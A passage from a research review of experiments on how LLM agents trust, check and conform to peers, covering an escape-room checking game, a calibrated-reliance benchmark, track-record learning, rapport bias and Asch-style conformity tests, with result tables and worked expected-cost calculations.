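Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. After one error in game 1, D answered correctly ten times in a row, yet Opus averaged 2.11 checks over those ten games, compared with 1.33 for a D that never erred. The design may explain part of this gap, because Chen continued the error-free series until checking levelled off but stopped the others after 11 games. Opus still cut its checks after a bad first game, since 2.11 is less than half of the memoryless 4.86. Good performance also restores people's confidence. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people watch a robot work and then bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Later successes repaired the damage done by a failure.

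Opus and Sonnet directed a larger share of their checks at D when its two errors came in consecutive games than when they were spread apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, 53% of Opus's checks and 57% of Sonnet's were on D's puzzle. When it failed in games 1 and 5, the shares were 37% and 24%. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so the spacing affected whom the models checked.

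Chen says the adjacent errors in games 4 and 5 also led agents to target D more than the spread errors did. That is true of Sonnet (39% against 24%) but not of Opus (27% against 37%). The average for the adjacent schedule includes the three games before D's first error, when the agents had no reason to suspect D, so it could hide a later rise. With at most ten series per schedule, differences of this size could also be due to chance.

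### Why constant checking lost

GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every scenario, from 3.80 coins per agent with a reliable D to 2.60 when D failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17 coins. The next table pools the scenarios in which D made errors and shows what happened to the agents. The two death columns combine Chen's survival rates with the share of deaths from each cause.

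| Model | Checks per game | Killed because nobody volunteered | Killed by a wrong password | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 10.6% | 5.0% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 12.3% | 4.1% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 13.6% | 3.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.91 | 19.9% | 5.6% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 21.6% | 4.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 55.6% | 0.6% | 43.8% |

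Flash's checks kept deaths from wrong passwords below 1% of its agents, compared with 3% to 6% for the other models. But each check uses a turn as well as a coin, and an agent dies in every round without a volunteer. Flash saved about four agents in a hundred from wrong passwords but lost more than half of them to delay.

A simplified calculation shows how strongly the rules favour trust. Suppose agent A is sure of everyone except D, all four agents are alive, and nobody else will volunteer this round. If D is right with probability q, A can volunteer at once and expect 4q coins. If A checks D's puzzle first, it has three coins left and a 75% chance of surviving the round, after which it is certain to escape, so it can expect 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 coins. Volunteering at once is therefore better whenever q is above 2.25/4, or 56%. In Chen's harshest schedule, D was right in 8 of 11 games, or 73%,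 which is still above that threshold. If waiting carried no risk of death, the threshold would be 75%, and checking D would be slightly better on that schedule.

Chen concludes that models that form trust also earn more, but this depends heavily on which models are compared. With a reliable D, GPT-5.4 mini scored 3.44, more than Opus (3.39) and Sonnet (3.08), even though it formed little or no trust by Chen's measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro formed trust and scored 3.79 with a reliable D, but its score fell to 1.92 when D failed in the first two games and to 1.86 when D failed in games 1 and 5. Sonnet scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro with a reliable D but lost less when D failed, and it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on four of the five schedules with errors. The link between trust and payoff therefore comes largely from Flash, which may have played badly for other reasons. A volunteer also gets no bonus for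 taking the risk, so an agent that waits may be hoping a teammate will go first rather than doubting the answers.

Chen warns policymakers against requiring agents to check one another as much as possible. The game shows that such a rule can backfire when delay is harmful, but the balance between checking and delay could be quite different in another system. Checks in the escape room are also unusually reliable, because the checker only has to do some easy arithmetic. *TeamBench* (2026) studied teams with a planner, an executor and a verifier on more realistic tasks. In a test on 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. In a separate comparison, verifiers approved 49% of the work that an automatic grader rejected. Those checks were often wrong, which is a different problem from checking too much.

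### Whether fewer checks mean trust

A constant preference for saving coins can't explain why agents in Chen's game checked at different rates with and without memory, because a check costs one coin either way. Opus also checked more after D erred, although the price had not changed. Models do respond to the price of information, however. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), agents could pay to reveal a danger to another agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid 99% of the time when the price was 0.15 and 4% when it was 0.40.

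An agent with memory could still check less for reasons other than D's reliability. After several games, its running summary may also record that the puzzles are easy, that unspent coins are the score and that waiting gets agents killed. Any of these lessons would make it check any partner less, and the memoryless version has none of them.

Opus's behaviour with the least reliable D suggests that general thrift isn't the whole explanation. When D failed in the first three games, Opus made an average of 2.59 checks per later game, still 47% below its memoryless level. If the memoryless version spread its checks evenly, it would make about 1.6 on D's puzzle and 3.2 on the other agents' puzzles. Opus made about 1.5 and 1.1. General thrift should have reduced checks on D as well as on the others. Opus seems to have kept checking the teammate with the bad record and saved its coins on the others,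 which looks much more like trust.

A cleaner test would keep the summary and change only its account of D. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, did something similar in a repeated trust game where agents saw the last 80 rounds. They replaced 78 of those rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The partner's record clearly mattered there, and the same substitution in the escape room would show how much of the fall in checking depends on D's record.

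Fewer checks could also come from Bayesian updating, in which an agent revises its estimate of D's error rate after each game. This is not really an alternative to trust, because a sensible trustor should rely more on a partner with a good record. It does make a prediction about the spacing of errors, though. Suppose that an agent begins by treating every error rate as equally likely, learns of every error and ignores their order. After f errors in n games, it expects D to fail next time with probability

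(f + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Averaged over the games in which D was right, this probability is 42% when D failed in games 1 and 2, 39% for games 1 and 5, and 34% for games 4 and 5. Opus's share of checks on D follows the same order but with much larger differences (53%, 37% and 27%), while Sonnet's follows a different order (57%, 24% and 39%). Counting errors alone therefore explains little of the effect of spacing. An agent that thinks D's errors may come in runs could reasonably react more strongly to two in a row, and Chen's data can't distinguish that from an overreaction.

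Chen uses "trust" in this experiment to mean "revealed restraint" and does not treat the results as evidence of what the models represent internally. Researchers who study how people use machines make a similar distinction. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* treats reliance as a behavioural stand-in for trust that usually correlates with it but also depends on workload and risk. The two can also recover at different speeds. In the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers watched the road more when the car swerved and went back to their videos soon after the swerving stopped. Their rated trust took longer to rebuild, so counting only their glances at the road would have suggested that it had already returned. For LLM agents, Buyl and colleagues found that stated trust did not predict investment, so agents that make few checks won't necessarily report high trust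 or invest more.

Comparison with the memoryless baseline also doesn't establish whether a model checked the right amount. Opus checked 73% less after experience with a reliable D, but perhaps it should have checked 50% or 100% less. Chu and Huang (2026) raise this point in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* about Chen's work and similar experiments, which don't establish whether a model that reacts to evidence about its partner also uses that evidence rationally.

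## Relying on imperfect partners: comparison with the best possible policy

How much an agent should rely on a partner depends on how often the partner fails, what a failure costs and what a check costs. Chu and Huang wrote scenarios that state all three, so they could calculate the best action at every point and compare it with the model's choice. They call reliance calibrated when the agent chooses the action with the lowest expected total cost, given the rules and everything it has seen so far. A calibrated agent may therefore leave a poor partner unchecked when mistakes cost little, and check an excellent one when a mistake would cost a great deal.

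In one scenario, an agent has to complete a job in area X, then one in area Y, then another in X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free, or pay for a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. In each area, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, with a 90% success rate, and is otherwise weak, with a 30% success rate. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12, and the backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability in X to good or weak with equal probability.

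Chu and Huang find the best action by working backwards from the last decision with two equations:

Qₜ(h, a) = E[cₜ | h, a] + Σₒ P(o | h, a) × Vₜ₊₁(h, a, o)

Vₜ(h) = minₐ Qₜ(h, a), with V₄ = 0

Here t is the number of the decision, a is a possible action, and h is the history, meaning the rules, the agent's earlier actions and the feedback it received. E[cₜ | h, a] is the expected immediate cost of the action, including fees and losses. The agent then sees feedback o with probability P(o | h, a). Vₜ₊₁ is the expected cost of the remaining decisions if the agent makes them as well as possible. Qₜ is therefore the total expected cost of choosing a now, and the best action has the lowest Qₜ. No decisions remain after the third, so V₄ is zero.

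If the agent delegates the first job and the partner succeeds, the probability that the partner is good in X rises from 70% to 87.5%, then falls to 72.5% after the software change. Delegating the last job then has an expected loss of 3.18, less than the 3.5 for a backup. If the partner fails the first job, the probability that it is good is 35% after the software change. The expected loss from delegating is then 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup.

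Delegating the first job has an expected cost of 1.12, compared with 1.8 for the backup. The outcome also helps the agent decide what to do with the third job, which lowers that job's expected cost from 3.5 to 3.27. The total expected cost over all three jobs is 6.63 if the agent delegates first and 7.54 if it starts with the backup. Delegating first would still be better if the backup for the first job cost only 1.0, because the expected saving of 0.23 on the third job exceeds the extra 0.12 on the first.

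### Seven models against the optimum

The benchmark contains 324 scenarios with three decisions each, covering 23 kinds of collaboration, such as responding to alarms, reviewing plans and teaching. Seven models made these decisions without a calculator or other tools. In the table, the excess cost is the extra expected cost of the model's choices, as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst available actions. The last column counts the pairs of test histories where the model made the best choice in both histories.

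| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions optimal | Excess cost | History pairs correct (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2% | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7% | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2% | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0% | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7% | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0% | 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2% | 29 |

DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores partly reflect formatting, because an unreadable response ended the scenario and counted as an error. At least 41 of DeepSeek's 72 failed scenarios and at least 49 of Qwen's 141 must have ended this way, given the number of decisions each model never reached. Haiku reached every decision, so its low score comes from the actions it chose.

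### Tests that cost more than they save

In one scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source of counterexamples. Without the test, the expected total cost is 10.009. The test would reduce later losses by only 0.046, so buying it raises the total to 10.262. Six of the seven models bought it, and Sol didn't. The mistake adds 2.5% to the expected cost and is easy to miss afterwards. Gemini, for example, saw the source pass the test and then made the best possible choices for the rest of the scenario.

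This scenario is one of 74 in which the agent can test one of two partners before one of them may be replaced. In 32 of these, testing wasn't worth the fee. Sonnet bought a test in 29 of the 32, Gemini in 26, Haiku in 21 and Sol in none. Across all models, 107 of the 108 needless tests were of the partner who was certain to stay, which is the more sensible choice because the result remains useful.

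More than half of the needless tests (61) would have been worthless even if they were free, because their results could not have lowered later costs. In the three-job scenario, for example, the agent might be offered a free trial run of its partner in X before the last job, after the partner had failed the first. Even if the partner passed, the expected loss from delegating would only fall from 5.88 to 3.95. That is still more than the 3.5 for the backup, so the agent would use the backup with or without the test.

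Haiku also skipped a test in 8 of the 42 scenarios where buying one was the best choice, and Qwen did so in 5.

### Reacting by the right amount

In each of the 36 pairs of histories, Chu and Huang kept the agent's earlier actions the same and changed either what the agent had observed or how the partner behaved. Each model made one decision per history, in separate conversations. The best action changes in 31 pairs and stays the same in five. One of the five uses the three-job scenario, where the partner's result on the Y job should not affect whether the agent delegates the last X job. Five models got all five pairs right and the other two missed one each, so irrelevant evidence rarely affected the models' choices.

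In a more revealing pair, the agent chooses a contract after its partner passes or fails a quality check. After a failure, the best choice is a performance contract, which costs more but can elicit extra effort. After a pass, the agent should keep the cheaper default contract. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and an even safer guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to be more cautious after a failure, but they bought too much protection both times. This was the only pair Gemini got wrong.

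Across the seven models, 28 of the 252 answers to these pairs were wrong. In 20 of the 28, the model changed or kept its action as required but made the wrong choice for at least one history. All 20 would have passed a test that only measured whether models react to evidence.

The models are prompted to minimise expected costs, so a preference for safety doesn't justify the extra protection. The extra protection might be reasonable in a real company that could not survive a single bad failure, but then the cost of a failure in the scenario should be higher.

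### Learning from ordinary work, and helping the right partner

In 15 scenarios, the best first action has a slightly higher immediate cost but gives the agent information that saves money later. For example, an agent can reserve the shipping routes suggested by two advisers, at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser for 1.860. Relying on one adviser shows the agent whether that adviser was right, while reserving both routes shows only whether at least one worked. Paying the extra 0.023 reduces the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Sol chose the more informative action in all 15 scenarios, Sonnet in one, and Haiku in none.

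Sonnet nevertheless paid for information when it came from an explicit audit. Seven of the 15 scenarios have a matching version in which the agent can pay an extra 0.4 for an audit, and the audit is the best choice. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, but it didn't choose the informative action in any of the seven scenarios without the audit. Qwen also bought every audit, and it chose the informative action in one of the seven. These models seem to account for the value of information more readily when an action is described as a check. That could also explain some of the needless tests, although seven scenarios are too few to be sure.

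Sonnet thus bought tests it didn't need and passed up nearly free information about its partners. Counting checks, as Chen did for the escape room in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), would be a poor way to measure how well Sonnet relied on them.

Models also sometimes helped the wrong partner. One assembly task needs both correct timing and compatible parts. Timing has a 69% chance of success, which support would raise to 85%, while the parts have a 55% chance, which support would raise to 78%. Support costs the same for either. Sonnet supported the parts, which gives the larger improvement. But timing matters more in the work that follows, so the expected total cost is lower with support for timing (12.39) than with support for the parts (14.31). Such errors were fairly rare. Haiku made the most, in 10 of 74 scenarios.

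### Giving the models the exact probabilities

A model could choose badly because it misjudges its partner or because it misjudges how to act on what it believes about the partner. To separate these causes, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and told the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner. Where the earlier history was the same in both runs, giving the probabilities corrected 26 decisions across the seven models and made 12 correct ones wrong. Qwen made eight of the 26 corrections, but only two of those eight remain if both responses must be valid. Six of Haiku's decisions became correct and five became wrong.

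The probabilities probably helped only somewhat because the model still has to work out which action has the lowest cost. But each model ran each scenario only once per condition, so some of the changes may be random variation. Even without the probabilities, Haiku might have fixed six decisions and spoiled five in a second run. Running the original prompts twice would show how much the answers vary by chance.

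The remaining errors could be mistakes in arithmetic rather than in trust, because the models had to evaluate many possible outcomes without tools. But random miscalculations would not easily explain why Sonnet bought all seven audits and none of the equivalent information, or why the models ran nearly all their needless tests on the same kind of partner. Rules of thumb such as "check before you commit" seem to explain these patterns better, though this is a guess based only on the models' choices.

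If the difficulty lies in weighing trade-offs, calculating them explicitly could help more than better estimates of the partner. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents compared the expected benefit of asking a user a question with the burden on the user. Across four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned methods. The users in these tasks know what they want, so the method would also need an estimate of reliability to handle a partner who may be wrong.

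### Learning from a track record

Outside such a benchmark, an agent usually has to infer a partner's reliability from its past work. *Σ-Mem* (2026) traces this idea to pre-LLM agent systems such as REGRET (2001) and TRAVOS (2006), which calculated trust from past interactions. An LLM agent usually gets a partner's record as text in its prompt, but the record may not affect its answer.

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues tested this with two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. A model had to answer a maths or programming question after seeing two peers' answers. One peer had been right on all five previous questions and the other wrong on all five. The record showed the peers' answers to those five questions without marking which were correct, so the model had to judge who had been right.

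The researchers trained the models to answer correctly using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers each question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above their average. In training, the reliable peer was always right, so a model could have scored 100% by identifying and following it.

Two diagnostic tests followed training. In the "Flip" test, the peer with the good record answered wrongly and the peer with the bad record answered correctly. In the "All Wrong" test, both peers were wrong. The table shows the share of questions the models answered correctly.

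| Model and task | What the peers show | Normal | Flip | All Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | Answers | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, maths | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen, programming | Answers | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen, programming | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, maths | Answers | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Llama, maths | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
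| Llama, programming | Answers | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, programming | Answers and reasoning | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

A model that relied on the record would have done very badly in the Flip test. Accuracy never fell by more than 10.8 points and sometimes rose, so the models were mostly choosing whichever current answer looked better. They also depended heavily on one of the two answers being right. Qwen solved 64.9% of the maths questions when trained without peers, but the version trained with peers' answers solved only 5.4% when both peers were wrong. The training probably encouraged this dependence, because one peer was always right and choosing between them was easier than solving the problem.

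### Judging the peers before seeing their new answers

Zhou and colleagues addressed this by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the record and summarises how reliable each peer is. In the second, it sees this summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the record. Because the model judges the peers before seeing their new answers, a persuasive new argument can't affect its judgement of them.

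Another version of the two-stage setup adds a reward for the first stage, worth 1 if the model names the most reliable peer and 0 otherwise. The reward for the second stage still depends on the final answer. When Qwen saw its peers' answers but not their reasoning, its accuracy on maths was 73.0% with a single stage, 75.7% with two stages and 81.1% with the added reward. When it also saw their reasoning, the figures were 86.5%, 94.6% and 100%.

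The added reward worked only with two stages. When Zhou and colleagues used it with a single prompt, accuracy on maths fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. In that setup, the model could use the new answers to guess which peer was reliable, and so earn the reward without learning to read the record.

In a harder version, each model saw four peers, three of which argued for wrong answers. With no extra training, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on general knowledge questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark rose from 84.4% without the record to 97.8% with the two-stage method. GPT-5-mini improved from 84.4% to 87.8%. When the peers were four ordinary models trying to answer correctly, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 92.5% to 85.0%.

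These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of splitting the task, because the baseline models had no record. The test sets are also small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so the drop from 92.5% to 85.0% on GPQA is a difference of three questions.

### When a trusted peer is suddenly wrong

The two-stage method makes models use the record, which also makes them vulnerable when a reliable peer fails. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash answered 90% of questions correctly on its own and 97.5% with the method, but only 35.0% in the Flip test. GPT-5-mini fell less, from 85.0% to 75.0%.

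Some drop is reasonable, since an agent should give weight to a peer's good record, but Gemini 3 Flash appears to have given it too much. If every error rate is equally likely at first, a peer with no errors in five questions has a one in seven chance of being wrong on the next. Gemini 3 Flash is wrong on one GPQA question in ten. If the two answers differ and the errors are independent, Gemini 3 Flash's own answer is about 1.5 times as likely to be right as the peer's (0.9 × 1/7 against 0.1 × 6/7). This calculation assumes that the model has worked out its own answer, which the two-stage method does not require.

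Zhou and colleagues added this step, so that the final prompt also included the model's independent reasoning. When all peers were wrong, the step raised Gemini 3 Flash's GPQA accuracy from 35.0% to 55.0% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 45.0% to 65.0%. Deutsch and Gerard's students also resisted the group better after writing down their own judgement. But even with this step, Gemini 3 Flash scored lower than the 72.5% it reached without the record.

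An agent could also give recent behaviour more weight. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), negotiating agents rate each other between 0 and 1 after every episode and combine the rating with their previous trust score. If the old score counted for 70% and the new rating for 30%, a partner at 0.9 would fall to 0.63 after a rating of zero. This would make the agent wary quickly, but it wouldn't protect the agent from the first failure.

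### Rapport in a simulated quiz

Models may also trust a peer for agreeing with them, even if the peer isn't especially accurate. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) studies this with KAIROS, a simulated quiz contest with 3,000 questions. The model first answers a question on its own. It then answers the same question again, this time with a prompt that shows four earlier rounds and three to six scripted peers, who agreed with the model in anywhere from none to all of those rounds.

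In the new round, a peer either repeats the model's answer or disagrees. If the model was right, a dissenting peer gives the wrong option that is either most or least plausible to the model. If the model was wrong, a dissenting peer gives either another plausible wrong answer or the correct one.

The first version of the paper uses "trust" for the level of past agreement. The version accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, uses "rapport". That term fits better because a peer could have perfect rapport with the model by copying its answers, even if the peer could not answer any question on its own.

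Qwen2.5-14B was much easier to mislead when peers had agreed with it before, but only slightly more willing to accept their corrections. When peers gave the least plausible wrong option, the model kept 73.6% of its correct answers if they had never agreed with it and 51.2% if they always had. Between the same two conditions, the share of its errors that it corrected rose from 67.1% to 72.5%. Even peers who had never agreed with the model therefore had considerable influence.

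### Why larger models can lose more accuracy

The effect of model size is harder to interpret. In the first version, which tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest lost the least accuracy when peers were present. Averaged over the original and trained versions of the models, the relative loss was 6.3% for the 3-billion models and 12.2% for the 14-billion model. The conference version included larger models, and those above 32 billion parameters lost 3.6%, compared with 5.7% for the smaller ones.

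The loss in accuracy also depends on how often a model is right to begin with. If p is its accuracy alone, R the share of correct answers it keeps and U the share of errors it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × U − p × (1 − R)

Suppose two models each keep 80% of their correct answers and correct 30% of their errors. A model that is right 40% of the time on its own gains 10 points from its peers, while one that is right 70% of the time loses 5. The two are equally easy to influence, but the better model has more correct answers to lose and fewer errors to fix. The small models' modest losses in the first version therefore don't show that they resisted peers better than larger ones. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model kept 67% of its correct answers, compared with 74% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

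### What prompting and training changed

Song and colleagues tried to make the models more robust with prompts. They first prompted the models to be confident and to evaluate their peers critically. On a set of maths problems, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy when working alone from 32% to 63%, but its accuracy with peers fell from 37% to 34%. In the conference version of the paper, the same kind of prompt increased the smaller models' average accuracy loss to 11.3%, while the larger models no longer lost accuracy. Prompting the models to reflect on their answer and revise it gave mixed results for the small models and made the Llama models considerably less robust.

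Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers, made the problem worse. The training examples included the peers' answers and the history of the contest. After training, the models corrected more of their errors, but the share of correct answers they kept fell by 16 percentage points. Llama 3.2-3B accepted 94.5% of corrections in one condition, up from 44.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B kept all its correct answers when peers supported them. Both changes could come from copying the peers more often. When peers disagreed by giving a plausible wrong answer, the fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than the originals.

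Reinforcement learning with GRPO worked better. The best version simply rewarded correct answers and let the model reason freely, and it averaged 65.6% accuracy alone and 60.7% with peers. Rewarding the model for staging a debate between different "voices" in its reasoning did not improve results further. The training made the models more accurate but not much more independent, since peers still caused a relative loss of about 7.5%, compared with 7.7% for untrained models.

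Including peers in the training prompts made Qwen2.5-7B better at solving reasoning problems with peers but worse at solving them alone. After training without peers, it solved 83.5% of a set of problems alone but only 65.3% with peers. After training with them, it solved 76.7% alone and 74.3% with peers. A developer who compared the two versions only on their solo scores would choose the one that does worse with peers.

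## A unanimous wrong majority: the line-judgement experiment repeated with LLMs

When a prompt gives no record of the peers' past answers, a model can only go by how many peers there are, whether they agree and what the prompt calls them. BenchForm, an early conformity benchmark, tests models with and without such a record. Weng, Chen and Wang (*Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, 2025) built it from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and ran it on 11 models, including GPT-4o.

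Each model first answers every question alone. It then answers in four settings where six scripted peers go first:

- In Correct Guidance, all six give the right answer.
- In Wrong Guidance, all six give the same wrong answer.
- In Trust, they answer correctly in earlier rounds and wrongly in the last one.
- In Doubt, they answer wrongly in earlier rounds and correctly in the last one.

For the last three settings, the benchmark uses this measure:

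conformity rate = questions right alone but wrong with peers ÷ questions right alone

This rate includes every new error, even one that no peer suggested, whereas Soffer and colleagues count only moves to the majority's answer. For Correct Guidance, the rate is the share of its own errors that the model corrects.

| Model | Correct Guidance: errors corrected | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
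| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Qwen2 7B followed the peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Llama 3.1 70B rarely followed them in either case.

"Conformity" is a misleading name for the rate in the Doubt setting. The peers' last answer there is correct and matches the one the model gave alone, so a model that changes its answer departs from the group. The high rates for the Llama models show distrust of peers with a bad record. Weng and colleagues also found that Llama 3 70B's rate in the Trust setting rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. They interpret this as a sign that longer interaction weakens independent thinking, but five correct rounds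 are also better evidence than one that the peers are reliable.

The researchers then asked two models why they had given answers that counted as conformity. Llama 3 70B's explanations acknowledged the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B's in only 7 of 260. A model's explanation of its answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it conformed.

### Larger groups and broken majorities

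BenchForm also tests dissenting peers, but unlike the truthful partner in Asch's experiment, the dissenter in its Trust setting answers correctly only in the last round, after being wrong in every earlier one. Adding one such dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's conformity rate from about 30% to 39.9%. Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can increase conformity, but the model had little reason to side with a peer that had always been wrong before.

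Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, stayed closer to the original experiment by using images. They tested 12 open-weight models that can process images. In the line task, a model is given a reference line and must choose which of two lines, A or B, matches it. Two similar tasks use colours and numbers of dots. For each model, the researchers kept only the images it answered correctly with certainty when alone. They then told it that up to ten other participants had chosen the wrong option, and measured the probability it gave to each letter.

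For most models, the probability of a wrong answer kept rising as the group grew, and some eventually followed the group almost every time. For a few larger models, the probability levelled off at three or four peers, much as it did for Asch's students. However, there may be no single human pattern to compare the models with. Bond's *Group Size and Conformity* analysed 125 experiments of Asch's type and found that the effect of group size depends on whether people answer in public or in private.

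Bellina and colleagues examined Qwen2.5 32B most closely and found that it conformed less when its peers were not unanimous. Its conformity fell markedly when a fifth of them gave the right answer and almost vanished when half did. It also rose steadily as the two colours became more alike. Across all the models, confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect on conformity once the difficulty of the image was taken into account. Most models also conformed more when told that others would see their answer, which resembles normative influence.

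Newer commercial models still follow groups, but apparently only towards plausible answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models filled in the blank in ten sentences, such as one about a plain-looking soup that was "surprisingly" something. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou first asked each model 100 times to see which words it used on its own. They then had it choose between its most common word and an alternative, with and without a group of participants who all chose whichever of the two the model picked less often.

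With ten participants, models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often when it was another word they had used themselves. The shift was 30 points for a new word with nearly the same meaning, 24 points for one with a partly different meaning, and zero for one that gave the sentence a largely different meaning. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made little difference.

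The words with a different meaning are the closest equivalent of Asch's wrong lines, since a synonym isn't an error. Asch's students often chose the wrong line when the majority did, but none of the 60 questions that paired a word of different meaning with the model's favourite showed a significant shift. On this narrow task, current models look harder to push into an obvious mistake than Asch's students were, but easy to steer between acceptable answers.

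### Seven peers from the same group or another

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks whose questions each had one right answer. The tasks consisted of a text version of the line task, science questions and logic puzzles. When seven unlabelled peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models adopted it in 13.3% of trials on average. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, did so in 40.8% of trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9%.

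Models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. Lucky guesses may explain part of this. A trial counts if the model answered correctly once on its own, and the smallest models got only 48% of the three-option line questions right. If such a model knew some of the answers and guessed evenly among the options otherwise, it would know 22% and guess another 26% correctly, so more than half of its correct answers would be guesses. Switching to the answer given by seven peers is reasonable when the original answer was a guess.

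The experimenters then assigned the model and its peers to groups. One sentence in the system prompt tells the model its group, and a label after each peer's name gives that peer's group. In the simplest version, the model is in Group Blue and the peers are in either Group Blue or Group Green. In another, the model is told it is an AI assistant, and the peers are labelled as either AI assistants or human participants. In the third, the peers are labelled as either models from the model's own family or GPT models.

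| Group labels | Own group is wrong | Other group is wrong | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

The conformity rate with unlabelled peers is 13.3%, or 6.7% when models reason. All three kinds of label made models follow their own group more than the other one. Meaningless colour labels had the largest effect, and swapping the colours changed almost nothing. Humans were the only out-group that models did not follow significantly less than unlabelled peers (11.8% compared with 13.3%). Soffer and colleagues suggest that training makes models take human input seriously, or that models assume unlabelled participants are human.

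People show the same pattern more strongly. *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) added group membership to Asch's task. Soffer and colleagues report that people conformed on 58% of trials when the majority belonged to their own group and 8% when it belonged to another, compared with 32% when there were no groups. They also quote 32% from Asch's 1951 report, so that figure may not come from the 1990 experiment.

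The Green label, which marked the majority as outsiders, cut the models' conformity by 68%, from 13.3% to 4.2%, close to the 75% cut that the human figures imply. Sharing a group with the majority raised conformity by only about a quarter in the models, compared with about four fifths in people.

### One ally among seven

Asch's students made far fewer errors when one partner gave the right answer. The LLM version tests this without group labels by having one of the seven peers answer correctly. Average conformity rose only slightly, from 13.3% to 14.1%. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but five smaller ones conformed more, and Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose by 9.6 points.

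If a model merely counts answers, one ally should have only a small effect. If each peer's answer shifts the odds by a factor of three, as in the earlier example, one ally among the seven lowers the odds for the wrong answer from 2,187 to 1 to 243 to 1. People react more strongly to one ally than counting would predict, probably because company makes it easier to stand apart from a group. Counting would also explain why the small and medium models gave up the wrong answer mainly as the allies approached and then reached a majority, but not why an ally made some of these models conform more.

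This does not necessarily conflict with Bellina and colleagues' finding that a few right answers help. Their result comes from a model with 32 billion parameters, and the larger models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment also conformed less with each additional ally. When a fifth of the ten peers answered correctly, the model also had two allies rather than one.

Group labels changed the effect of an ally. The next table shows conformity averaged over the three kinds of label.

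| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

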